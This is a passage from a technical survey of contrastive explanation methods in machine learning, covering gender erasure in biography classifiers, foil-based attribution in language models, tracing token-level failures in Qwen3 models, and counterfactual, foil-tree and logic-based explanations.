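With the contrastive shift, one can fix the foil and find which parts of the input best explain why the output is paralegal rather than attorney, or fix a feature, such as gender, and find the foils against which it matters most. The biography result is an example of the second use.

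For a single input and a fixed foil, the ranking is straightforward. Every removal starts from the same logit difference, and the more it lowers that difference, the larger the shift. The shift therefore puts the features in the same order as the contrastive erasure scores in the last section. (Averages over many inputs can change the order, because each input starts from a different logit difference.)

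Ranking foils for a fixed feature is harder to interpret, because each foil starts from its own logit difference. In the small example, attorney and surgeon tie when ranked by how much gender adds to the logit difference, but attorney comes far ahead when ranked by contrastive shift. It would be sensible to report both, because contrastive shift better shows which decisions would change without gender, and gender's contribution to the logit difference better shows how heavily the model weighs it.

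The shift can also mislead when a removal makes both classes improbable. Suppose the fact and foil start with probabilities of 90 and 9 per cent, and removing a phrase lowers them to 0.2 and 0.4 per cent because a third class takes over. The fact's share of their combined probability falls from 91 to 33 per cent, a large shift of 0.58, although the model now gives almost no weight to either class. If the probabilities fell to 0.9 and 0.09 per cent instead, the shift would be zero, although the combined probability would have fallen from 99 to about 1 per cent. Reports of the shift should therefore include the combined probability.

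Each value also covers just one foil. A biography in this collection has 27 possible foils, and the measure gives no rule for combining them or for deciding which one a user has in mind.

### What else the erasure removes

A contrastive shift of 0.804 shows the effect of gender only if the erasure removed gender and nothing else. Later research gives reasons to doubt that it did.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, tested INLP on BERT by removing grammatical information and checking how well the model still predicted words. Removing the grammatical roles of words lowered accuracy from 94 to 9 per cent, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 5 per cent, so most of the damage can't be attributed to the loss of grammatical information. The same happened for one of the two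 other properties they tested. Two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, needed to remove far fewer directions and did more damage than random removal in all three cases.

Removing gender should do less general damage. The test involved 41 grammatical roles and 779 projections, whereas the biographies record gender as one of two values, so each round of INLP removes only one direction. General damage would also tend to affect many pairs of occupations, and the drop from 0.804 to 0.225 suggests a more specific effect.

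A more serious problem is that gender correlates with occupation. Most of the paralegals are women, so words about paralegal work also help to predict that the person is a woman. INLP may therefore remove some of the model's information about paralegal work along with gender, which would also push its output towards attorney. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proved that in the worst case, INLP's first step damages the features needed for the main task and leaves the unwanted concept untouched. This kind of error would be greatest for pairs with very different gender proportions, so the gap between the top two pairs doesn't rule it out.

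Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) used the same collection of biographies in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. They varied how strongly gender was correlated with being a professor, removed gender with several methods, and retrained the output layer. The stronger the correlation, the more accuracy LEACE lost compared with their method, SPLICE, which removes gender while preserving the correlation between the representation and the occupation.

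They also tested language models without retraining, which is closer to the situation in an explanation. They prompted the models with text about people in various jobs and measured the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. Some jobs have a gender by definition, such as waitress, while others have one only by stereotype, such as plumber. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the stereotype with LEACE worked, but it also weakened the effect of definitional gender. One step on the definitional gender scale multiplied the odds by 19 before erasure, by less than 8 after LEACE, and by 13 after SPLICE.

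INLP also removes only what a linear classifier can detect. This is less of a problem at the last layer, because the step from h to the logits is linear, so the average logit difference is the same for men and women once linear erasure has fully succeeded. At an earlier layer, the rest of the network could recover gender from any remaining non-linear traces. But erasing gender at the last layer doesn't show how it influenced earlier processing, such as whether the model represented "assisted with cases" differently in a woman's biography.

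Better tools for repeating the measurement now exist. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a method that reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT's representations of the biographies to about 56 per cent, roughly chance, while accuracy for occupation stayed at about 74 per cent. With an earlier method, Obliviator, occupation accuracy was only 56 to 61 per cent at the same level of erasure. Recomputing the shift for each pair of occupations with such a method would show how much of the 0.804 comes from gender.

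### Evidence from later models

Eberle and colleagues found a smaller effect of the foil in nine models that classified biographies from five medical occupations. They computed the rank correlation between each model's contrastive and ordinary attributions, where 1 means that both rank the words identically. It was 0.88 to 0.93 for three sizes of RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. For RoBERTa at least, naming a foil usually changed the ranking only slightly.

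This is compatible with the 2021 results, because an average over many biographies can hide a few pairs in which the credit shifts a lot. With only five occupations, there are also few close pairs. Eberle and colleagues also found that the two kinds of attribution differed more when the model's top two classes were close in probability. In those cases, a user is more likely to wonder why the model rejected the runner-up. In one biography, the most important word for "nurse" was "worked" without a foil and "abortion" with one.

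The classifier also showed signs of relying on gender. Gendered words appeared among the five highest-scoring words most often for nurse and surgeon, the two occupations with the greatest gender imbalance in the data (91 per cent of nurses were women and 85 per cent of surgeons were men).

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, changed only the first name in the text instead of using erasure. They asked four newer language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to name the occupation in biographies from all 28 classes, trying 470 names in each. Llama recognised pastors more often when they had typically male names, and dietitians more often when they had typically female ones.

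In the examples given, the model's mistakes are the kind one would expect from the 2021 result. It labelled an author of Christian devotional books for sports fans a "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan, but a "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Khadijah. It labelled a specialist in sports nutrition a "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie, but a "personal trainer" when it was Hunter. In each case, changing the name switched the prediction between two occupations that the rest of the text supported. But these are only two chosen examples, and the main results measure how often the model recognised each occupation, not which wrong one it chose instead. They confirm that newer models still rely on gender but don't repeat the comparison across pairs.

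*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) has the same aim as the 2021 paper but doesn't use the projection or the share of probability. It divides the logit difference among visual concepts that an algorithm extracts from an image classifier, so a confident prediction doesn't shrink the credits. It also reports each concept's effect on the two logits separately, which shows whether a concept with low credit supports both classes or neither.

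When the explanation contrasted beagle with English foxhound, several concepts strongly raised both logits, so their effects partly cancelled out. One of these concepts was among the most important for beagle overall but mattered much less in this comparison, and another favoured foxhound. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts favoured beagle.

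Visser and colleagues then removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the logit difference more than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking's advantage over a ranking for the fact alone was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. But for close pairs such as beagle and foxhound, removing the top concepts also changed how strongly the model favoured dogs over everything else, so even the concepts that best separated the two breeds carried evidence common to both.

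## Language models: one token rather than another

The biography classifier chose among 28 occupations, whereas a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. The token has to have the right part of speech, number or tense, and meaning. An attribution for the chosen token's logit mixes the evidence for all of these.

Yin and Neubig illustrate this with GPT-2, which completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input tends to give the most credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing" and would fit just as well after "from". With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog", because barking is more typical of dogs than crying. With "walking" as the foil, it goes to "stop", because people usually want to stop something unpleasant.

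Invented contributions to four logits show how this works:

| Word | barking | crying | walking | barks | barking minus crying | barking minus walking | barking minus barks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

When the logit of "barking" is explained on its own, "from" ranks first, although it only favors "barking" over forms such as "barks". This ranking isn't wrong, because "from" rules out most of the vocabulary, but a person who asks why the model wrote "barking" probably takes the grammar for granted.

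Similarly, a model translating "You cannot bring your dog here" into French had produced "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and then chose the formal "votre" for "your". The ordinary explanation credited only words in the English sentence, which don't show how formal the French should be. When the foil was the informal "ton", the explanation also credited "Vous" and "pouvez", which are formal.

Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit brings in a foil, but one averaged over the whole vocabulary. For 120 factual questions, Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, explained the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens and compared how each explanation ranked the prompt tokens. The rank correlation was only 0.57 between logit and log-probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last two can rank the prompt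 tokens differently because Nguyen used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of inputs between a reference input and the real one. At each input, the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by a multiplier that is the same for every feature, but that multiplier changes from one input to the next.

### Known grammatical evidence

To test whether naming a foil gives better explanations, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of paired English sentences in which one small change makes a sentence ungrammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" becomes ungrammatical if "themselves" is changed to "herself". They took 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets, covering five grammatical phenomena, and wrote rules to mark the word that determines which form is correct, here "teenagers". They then checked how high each explanation ranked that word.

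One of their measures is the *mean reciprocal rank*. An explanation scores 1 if it ranks the marked word first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and the measure is the average over all sentences. These are some of the results for GPT-2 with gradient × input:

| Choice to explain | Average distance to the marked word, in tokens | Random scores | Fact alone | Fact against foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
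| Katherine can't help *herself* / *himself* | 2.9 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| A sketch of lights *doesn't* / *don't* appear | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phillip was lifting this *mouse* / *mice* | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| This person shouldn't criticize this upset *child* / *children* | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Contrastive explanations did better in most of the 12 sets, but much worse when "this" came directly before the noun. This is probably because ordinary gradient × input favours the preceding token whatever prediction it is used to explain, and in those sentences the preceding token is the marked word. When an adjective separates "this" from the noun, ordinary gradient × input scores lower than random numbers. Yin and Neubig found that, for most methods, the advantage of naming a foil grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction.

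The pattern was less regular in GPT-Neo, the other model tested. For the choice between "herself" and "himself", both contrastive gradient × input and contrastive erasure did slightly worse than the ordinary versions. BLiMP also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since an explanation scores well if it picks the word a linguist would pick. A model could get "themselves" right for some other reason, and an explanation that correctly showed this would score lower.

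### Which foils share an explanation

Yin and Neubig also asked which foils call for the same evidence. They used the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as facts and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each fact, they explained the choice of that fact over every foil in 500 Wikipedia sentences, joined each foil's explanations into one list of scores, and clustered the foils with similar lists. With gradient × input, the fact's part of the score is the same for every foil, so two foils are grouped together when the same words make them more or less likely.

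Many of the groups matched grammatical categories. When the fact was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and "hers". For "man", a group contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "ship", "acid" and "glass". For "page", a group contained plurals such as "tabs", "icons" and "doors". The groups don't simply reflect similarity between word embeddings, since the nearest neighbours of "she" include "he" and "they", and those of "tabs" include "tab".

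A single fact can have several such groups. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words like "Asian" and "Italian". In a sentence about general relativity, GPT-2 relied on the word "relativity" to choose "black" over other colours, presumably because the text was about to mention black holes. Other groups were less informative. One group for "five" consisted largely of the most common words in English, such as "the", "to" and "in", and no group separated singular from plural pronouns.

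*Prototype Language Models* (2026) describes a model designed to make such comparisons easy. The model computes each token's logit by adding contributions from a few learned patterns, called prototypes, and a remainder. For "it can be fixed with a little", the likely next words include "help", "bit" and "love". "Help" comes mainly from prototypes for practical help and social support, "bit" comes from an idiom prototype, and "love" comes from one that also supports "care" and "kindness". Subtracting one token's contributions from another's gives an exact contrast for any pair. But the prototypes represent patterns in the training text, so the contrast doesn't show which words of the prompt activated them.

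### Finding the token where a failure began

The pairs in BLiMP come ready-made. To explain a real mistake, someone first has to find the token where it began and an alternative to compare it with. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried this on 926 failures by small models from the open Qwen3 series. The failures came from four benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (long tasks for AI agents), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming). The procedure had four steps:

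1. Four large language models each proposed the earliest token at which the output left a correct path. People then checked the cases where at least two of them agreed.
2. The researchers looked through the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that would plausibly lead to a better continuation. If there was none, they tried a larger model's top ten, and after that they chose a token by hand.
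3. They kept the pair only if putting the new token in place of the wrong one actually restored a correct answer.
4. They dropped pairs whose logits differed by 1 or less, partly because numerical rounding alone can shift the difference by about 0.5.

Most failures did not survive this:

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable pair | No valid alternative token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
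| GAIA2 | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

On EvalPlus, the researchers lost another 43.3 per cent because they couldn't identify where the error began. The third step selects failures that depend on a single token, so the results provide little evidence about the 59 to 83 per cent that didn't yield a pair. The percentages imply about 145 usable pairs for the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but an appendix describes 57 as the full set, so the sample may be smaller.

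### Tracing the difference back to the prompt

Tan and colleagues divided each logit difference among the input tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which researchers had earlier used to trace a class's score back to the pixels of an image. The method starts with the logit difference at the output and works backwards. At each layer, it divides a unit's credit among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit's value of 5 came from contributions of 3 and 2, and its credit is 10, it passes back 6 and 4. Their version, AttnLRP, adds rules for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. For example, where the network multiplies two quantities, each gets half of the credit.

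*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to trust this choice. Arras and colleagues took about 29,000 samples of real text, explained why each model preferred a singular verb to a plural one or the reverse, and checked how high each method ranked the verb's subject. On a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81, contrastive gradient × input had 0.41, and random scores had 0.33. On the smaller GPT-2 model, contrastive gradient × input did no better than random, so naming a foil doesn't make up for a poor method. ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues designed to trace each layer's contribution back to the input words, did best on GPT-2, with 0.81 against 0.63 for AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why the ranking of methods depends on the model family, and they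 didn't test Qwen.

In Tan and colleagues' results, a positive score means a token supported the wrong output, and a negative score means it supported the correct alternative. One IFEval prompt asked for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, but its score was not negative in this model, though it was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B.

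An EvalPlus task was to write a function that returns the even digits between *a* and *b*, regardless of which is larger. The model started its loop at *a* instead of the smaller of the two. Much of the credit for this mistake went to "(a" in the function's first line, which is irrelevant to where the loop should start.

On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, scores like these were enough to understand most of the failures. For the rest, Tan and colleagues also recorded how credit flowed between layers. In one case the model should have written an opening double bracket but wrote "First", by a margin of 5.25, although several words in the prompt strongly supported the bracket. In the layer-by-layer record, support for the bracket overtook support for "First" at layer 16 but fell behind again in later layers.

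Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even with this record. In one, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating (1.0175)²⁰ and had written "1.4", then added a 0 instead of a 1. The model has to calculate the correct digit, which no word in the prompt contains, so scores for the prompt's words are unlikely to reveal the error. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons instead. In another MATH failure, support for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from the start-of-text marker and hardly at all from the reasoning.

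Deciding whether a failure counted as explained required judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on 47 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark, and on 88 per cent of EvalPlus cases after discussing the categories. The most common diagnosis on all four benchmarks was that the model gave relevant words too little weight. This is nearly true by definition, because the model preferred another token to the correct one, so whatever supported the correct token must have been too weak. The explanation is useful because it identifies which words were given too little weight.

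### Larger models and later training

Tan and colleagues then ran the 1.7B and 4B models on the IFEval prompts that Qwen3-0.6B had failed, keeping the same pairs of tokens. The logit difference usually fell below zero, which means the larger models preferred the correct token. The total score for the instruction part of the prompt was not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones. In the cases that the larger models still got wrong, the scores hardly changed with model size.

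They found a similar trend in the later training of Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected its failures at step 1,000 of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The largest change came by step 2,000, with another between steps 8,000 and 10,000. In both, the scores fell mostly for the task description and the answer so far, while the instructions' scores fell more steadily. The next stage, which trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered all three further. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed them less.

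Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models really improve and don't just exploit misleading cues, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The scores roughly add up to the logit difference, so some of them have to fall when a model comes to prefer the correct token. The cases were also chosen because the weakest model got them wrong, so any other model is likely to do better on them. The scores do show where the change happened, and the shift towards the instructions is the most convincing part.

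### How far the credit moved with another alternative

Tan and colleagues chose the alternative token by a strict rule, and in an appendix they tested how much that choice matters. They picked 12 of the failures at random and tried three other alternatives for each. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. They concluded that their findings were stable and that a looser rule might have been acceptable.

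This seems to conflict with the "barking" example, where a new foil moved all the credit from one word to another, but the overlap covers only positive scores. Those scores show support for the wrong token, which was the same in every comparison. A new foil changes only what the method subtracts, so it should affect the negative scores most. Plausible foils at one point in a text may also resemble each other, whereas Yin and Neubig picked "crying" and "walking" to bring out different words. With only 12 cases, the result suggests that a rough choice of foil may be enough for finding what pushed a model towards its mistake, but it doesn't show that the same is true for finding what should have counted against that mistake.

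### Words and whole answers

Many words take up more than one token, which makes it harder to contrast one word with another. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, dealt with this problem in models that translate English speech into French, Italian and Spanish text. To translate "I am curious" into Italian, such a model has to choose between the feminine "curiosa" and the masculine "curioso", and they wanted to know which parts of the audio decided the choice. They multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens and also required the next token to start a new word or be punctuation, because the masculine "professore" is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa".

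They found a second problem in the usual contrastive score when it uses probabilities. Suppose "curiosa" has a probability of 0.9 and "curioso" 0.001, and we mask two parts of the recording in turn:

| Part masked | curiosa | curioso | Fall in curiosa minus fall in curioso | Contrastive shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "curious" | 0.1 | 0.00011 | 0.799 | 0 |
| a cue to the speaker's gender | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.409 | 0.018 |

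The word "curious" gets the highest difference score, although masking it does not change the choice of gender. This happens because the foil's probability is so small that subtracting its change hardly matters. In the experiments with French, heatmaps based on this score had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary heatmaps, compared with 0.33 for those based on the contrastive shift. A logit difference would avoid the problem because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and masking "curious" does not change that ratio.

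When the researchers removed the 5 per cent of the audio that mattered most for a feminine form, the model switched to the masculine in over 70 per cent of the cases where it still produced one of the two forms. Switches from masculine to feminine levelled off at about 30 per cent. Conti and colleagues suspect that the masculine is the model's default, in which case there may be no masculine cue in the audio to remove.

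Even when both options are single tokens, the comparison takes everything the model has already written as given. Nguyen gives the example of translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict "noir", so they get much of the credit, even though the meaning comes from "black". Across the 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the credit, compared with 25 per cent for the question. When Nguyen held those tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. Using a foil at the last step doesn't explain why the model took the earlier steps, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors that build up over several steps of reasoning. They propose comparing phrases or whole steps instead.

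One can score a whole answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σ log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes this sum to the words of the prompt. Subtracting the same attributions for a rival answer would give a contrastive explanation. If both answers open with the same words, the terms for those words cancel. But after the answers diverge, each token depends on a different preceding text, so the difference no longer compares two options for the same position.

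The length of the answers also affects the comparison. If every token had a probability of one half, a five-token answer would score about 3.5 higher in natural-log probability than a ten-token answer, whatever the two answers meant. Comparing only the first token of each answer avoids this, but it may explain a choice of wording rather than a choice of answer. For example, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" begin differently but give the same answer.

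Other methods compare prompts instead of specifying a rival answer. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps a response fixed, masks parts of the prompt, and divides the change in the response's score among the masked tokens. *CELL your Model* (2024) looks for edits to the prompt that lead to a less preferable or contradictory response.

*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) subtracts a model's internal representation of one prompt from that of another and identifies which tokens the result favours. At the middle layers, the representations of "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" each mostly favour common words such as "not" and "more". Subtracting cold from hot brings out "delicious" and "flavor", while the reverse brings out "grooming". Tuomi stresses that the choice of prompts determines what such a comparison can reveal.

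## Comparing two inputs: the smallest change that alters the prediction

Contrastive credits show which features favoured the fact over the foil, but a person whose loan application failed usually wants a counterfactual, which shows what would have to change for the model to predict approval. The features that would have to change need not be the ones with the most credit.

The three-word biography shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the classifier also recognises a fourth word, "audit", which does not occur in the biography and would add 7 to the accountant logit:

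| Change to the biography | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 5 | 0 | dentist |
| delete "medical" | 4 | 3 | 0 | dentist |
| delete "surgery" | 5 | 2 | 0 | dentist |
| delete "teeth" | 3 | 5 | 0 | surgeon |
| delete all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| add "audit" | 6 | 5 | 7 | accountant |

When the foil is surgeon, the answer to both questions is "teeth", because it is the only word with a positive credit and deleting it changes the output to "surgeon". When the foil is accountant, the answers differ completely. All three words favour dentist over accountant, but no combination of deletions produces "accountant". Only adding a word can do that, and an attribution that divides credit among the words in the text can't give any to a word that isn't there. The absence of "audit" is a *pertinent negative*, because the model predicts "dentist" only while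 that word is missing.

Deleting a word with a lot of credit may also leave the prediction unchanged. If the biography also contained "molars", worth another 3 points for dentist, then "teeth" and "molars" would each have a credit of 3 against surgeon. Deleting either one would still leave dentist ahead by 6 to 5.

### Pertinent negatives and pertinent positives

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea of a pertinent negative from medicine and criminology. In their example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. They pair each pertinent negative with a *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same output.

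Their method searches for a pertinent negative by choosing an addition δ to the input x that makes this sum as small as possible:

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

where f(δ) = max{score of the fact − highest score of any other class, −κ}, with the scores computed for x + δ.

- The first term rewards a change of class. For the unaltered biography, f is 6 − 5 = 1. Adding "audit" makes the difference 6 − 7 = −1. If κ is 0, f can't fall below 0, so a bare change of class is enough. A κ of 2 would reward the search until the new class led by 2.
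- The second and third terms penalise large changes. ‖δ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the changes and pushes most of them to exactly zero, while ‖δ‖₂² adds up their squares.
- The last term penalises unnatural inputs. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress natural inputs and then rebuild them. It tends to rebuild strange inputs badly, so the gap between x + δ and its rebuilt version is a rough measure of strangeness.

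Each search starts with δ at zero and takes 1,000 steps. Each step adjusts δ to lower the sum, sets small entries to zero, and allows only additions. The next search uses a different c, ten times larger if the class never changed. After nine searches, the method keeps the smallest δ that changed the class.

For a pertinent positive, δ must be part of the input, and the method scores δ alone instead of x + δ. It also reverses the loss f, so that the fact must still score highest. In the biography, the smallest pertinent positive is "teeth", which by itself gives dentist 3 points and the other classes none.

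On handwritten digits, the pertinent negatives are easy to understand. One 3 lacked a short horizontal line at the top that would have made it a 5, and a 4 lacked the line that would have closed it into a 9. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested the method on a company's invoices, which a network sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts judged explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 90.3 per cent of the pertinent positives and 94.7 per cent of the pertinent negatives. They accepted 86.6 per cent of the positive features found by LIME and 88.2 per cent of those found by layer-wise relevance propagation. For pertinent positives, this is a difference of fewer than two invoices from either method. The experts judged whether an explanation was suitable, which tests its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

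Dhurandhar and colleagues report that adding the pertinent negatives changed the predicted class every time, but this follows from the procedure, which keeps only changes that alter the class.

The method doesn't let the user choose the foil. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor and was for a risky type of goods. Its rating could have changed to low or high, and the search found that high required a smaller change. The pertinent negative was therefore that the vendor was not on a list of forbidden parties. This explains why the invoice wasn't rated high risk, but the vendor would probably rather know why it wasn't rated low risk.

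### Rules from a local tree

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, start from a chosen foil instead. Their method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any classifier:

1. Take the fact from the model and the foil from the user. If the user names none, use the second most probable class.
2. Collect data points, either generated or from an existing dataset, and label each with the model's output.
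3. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other classes, giving more weight to points that resemble the input.
4. Find the leaf of the tree that contains the input (the *fact-leaf*) and the nearest leaf labelled with the foil (the *foil-leaf*), counting the decisions between them.
5. Remove the decisions that both paths share. Merge the remaining conditions on the foil-leaf's path where they concern the same feature, and report them.

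For example, suppose a classifier has labelled an iris with a petal width of 0.2 cm "setosa", and the foil is another species, versicolor. The tree first tests whether the petal is wider than 0.8 cm. If it is, the tree tests whether it is at most 1.7 cm wide and, if so, labels the flower "versicolor". The input fails the first test. The two conditions for versicolor combine into one, so the explanation is that the petal would have to be between 0.8 and 1.7 cm wide.

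The direction of the conditions is easy to get wrong. According to a sample dialogue in the paper, a setosa would need a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm to be versicolor. This seems backwards, since every setosa in the Iris data has petals narrower than 0.8 cm and every versicolor has wider ones.

Across three datasets with 4 to 13 features and four types of model, the explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. The trees agreed well with the models (average F1 score 0.93). But a tree only approximates the model, and van der Waa and colleagues did not test whether changing an input to meet the conditions would make the model itself predict the foil. For three of the four diabetes models, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil.

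The nearest foil-leaf may cover only a few points or classify them badly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest preferring more accurate leaves further away, though this makes explanations longer. Swapping fact and foil can also change the explanation, because the method then trains a different tree.

### Rewriting a text to get the foil

Rules like these suit tables of measurements, but for text, the new input has to be something a person could have written. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) use a second language model to edit the input, while the classifier being explained stays fixed.

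In the first stage, the editor learns what texts of each class look like. The method masks the tokens with the largest gradient norms for a text's label, puts the label in front of the text, and trains the editor to restore the missing words. In the second stage, it makes the edit:

1. Mask the most important tokens of the text and put the foil's label in front.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
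3. Repeat with more or less of the text masked, to find the smallest amount that produces the foil.
4. If no version succeeds, keep the three that came closest and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

The edits nearly always worked, but they weren't always small. The ranges cover two versions of the training:

| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17–19% |
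| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99% | 26–27% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 92–95% | about 33% |

The editor changed far fewer words if it was given the foil. When Ross and colleagues left the labels out of both stages, the share of words changed in film reviews rose from 17 to 37 per cent.

One paper illustrates the role of the foil with the question "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?", whose answer is "the drawer". Deleting "not" changes the answer to "on the bed", while replacing "clean" with "dirty" changes it to "in the laundry hamper". In the paper's main evaluation, though, the foil was always the second most probable answer, so the results don't show how much the edits for a given text depend on the foil.

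The edits also showed that the classifier used numerical ratings as a shortcut. In one favourable film review, the editor changed the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and left most of the praise alone, and the classifier switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues examined 902 edits that had changed at most 5 per cent of the words, and found that the editor removed or inserted some tokens, including ratings, far more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. An attribution could have shown that "7/10" mattered, but the edit shows that a lower rating can outweigh the remaining praise.

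Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough to change the prediction. In a 200-word review, 17 per cent is about 34 words, and the edit doesn't show which of them were necessary. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds for a film review.

### Sets of features that allow or prevent a change

A search of this kind can also miss a smaller change. Logic-based methods avoid this by translating the classifier into formulas and using a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can hold together. The solver can then settle what happens for every possible input, without running the classifier on each one. Researchers in this field use two definitions:

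- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of features that guarantees the output. If these features keep their values, the class stays the same whatever the other features are.
- A *contrastive explanation*, in this technical sense, is a minimal set of features that allows the output to change. If all the other features keep their values, at least one choice of new values for these gives a different class.

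In symbols, if x is the original input and y ranges over all possible inputs, the conditions on an abductive set A and a contrastive set C are:

for every y: if yᵢ = xᵢ for all i in A, then class(y) = class(x)

for some y: yᵢ = xᵢ for all i not in C, and class(y) ≠ class(x)

"Minimal" means that no feature can be left out of the set, not that there is no smaller set elsewhere.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an abstract example that we can restate as a loan decision. The lender applies three rules in order:

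1. If the applicant has no income and no savings, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has no unpaid debt, approve.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

An applicant with no income, no savings and an unpaid debt gets a refusal. The lack of income and savings guarantees a refusal whatever the debt, and the debt guarantees a refusal by itself, so the two abductive explanations are {income, savings} and {debt}. To be approved, the applicant has to clear the debt and have either an income or savings, so the contrastive explanations are {income, debt} and {savings, debt}.

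Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. If the contrastive explanations are {income, debt} and {savings, debt}, for example, the abductive explanations are {debt} and {income, savings}.

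If a set of fixed features includes no feature from some contrastive explanation, we can alter the output by changing the features in that explanation, so the fixed features don't guarantee the output. If the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, changing the remaining features can't alter the output.

For the biography, each of the four words is either present or absent. The contrastive explanations are {teeth} and {audit}. The only abductive explanation is {teeth, audit}, meaning that "teeth" is present and "audit" is absent. The pertinent positive was "teeth" alone because the method for finding it leaves everything else blank. An abductive explanation must hold whatever values the other features take, so here it also includes the pertinent negative, the absence of "audit".

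Ignatiev and colleagues listed all abductive and contrastive explanations for ensembles of decision trees trained on six datasets, including income and criminal reoffending data. This took an average of about 0.1 to 17 seconds per input, depending on the dataset. There were more contrastive than abductive explanations, but the contrastive ones tended to be smaller and often contained a single feature. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies the same definitions to concepts in images, so its explanations consist of things a person can recognise.

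### Any other class or a named foil

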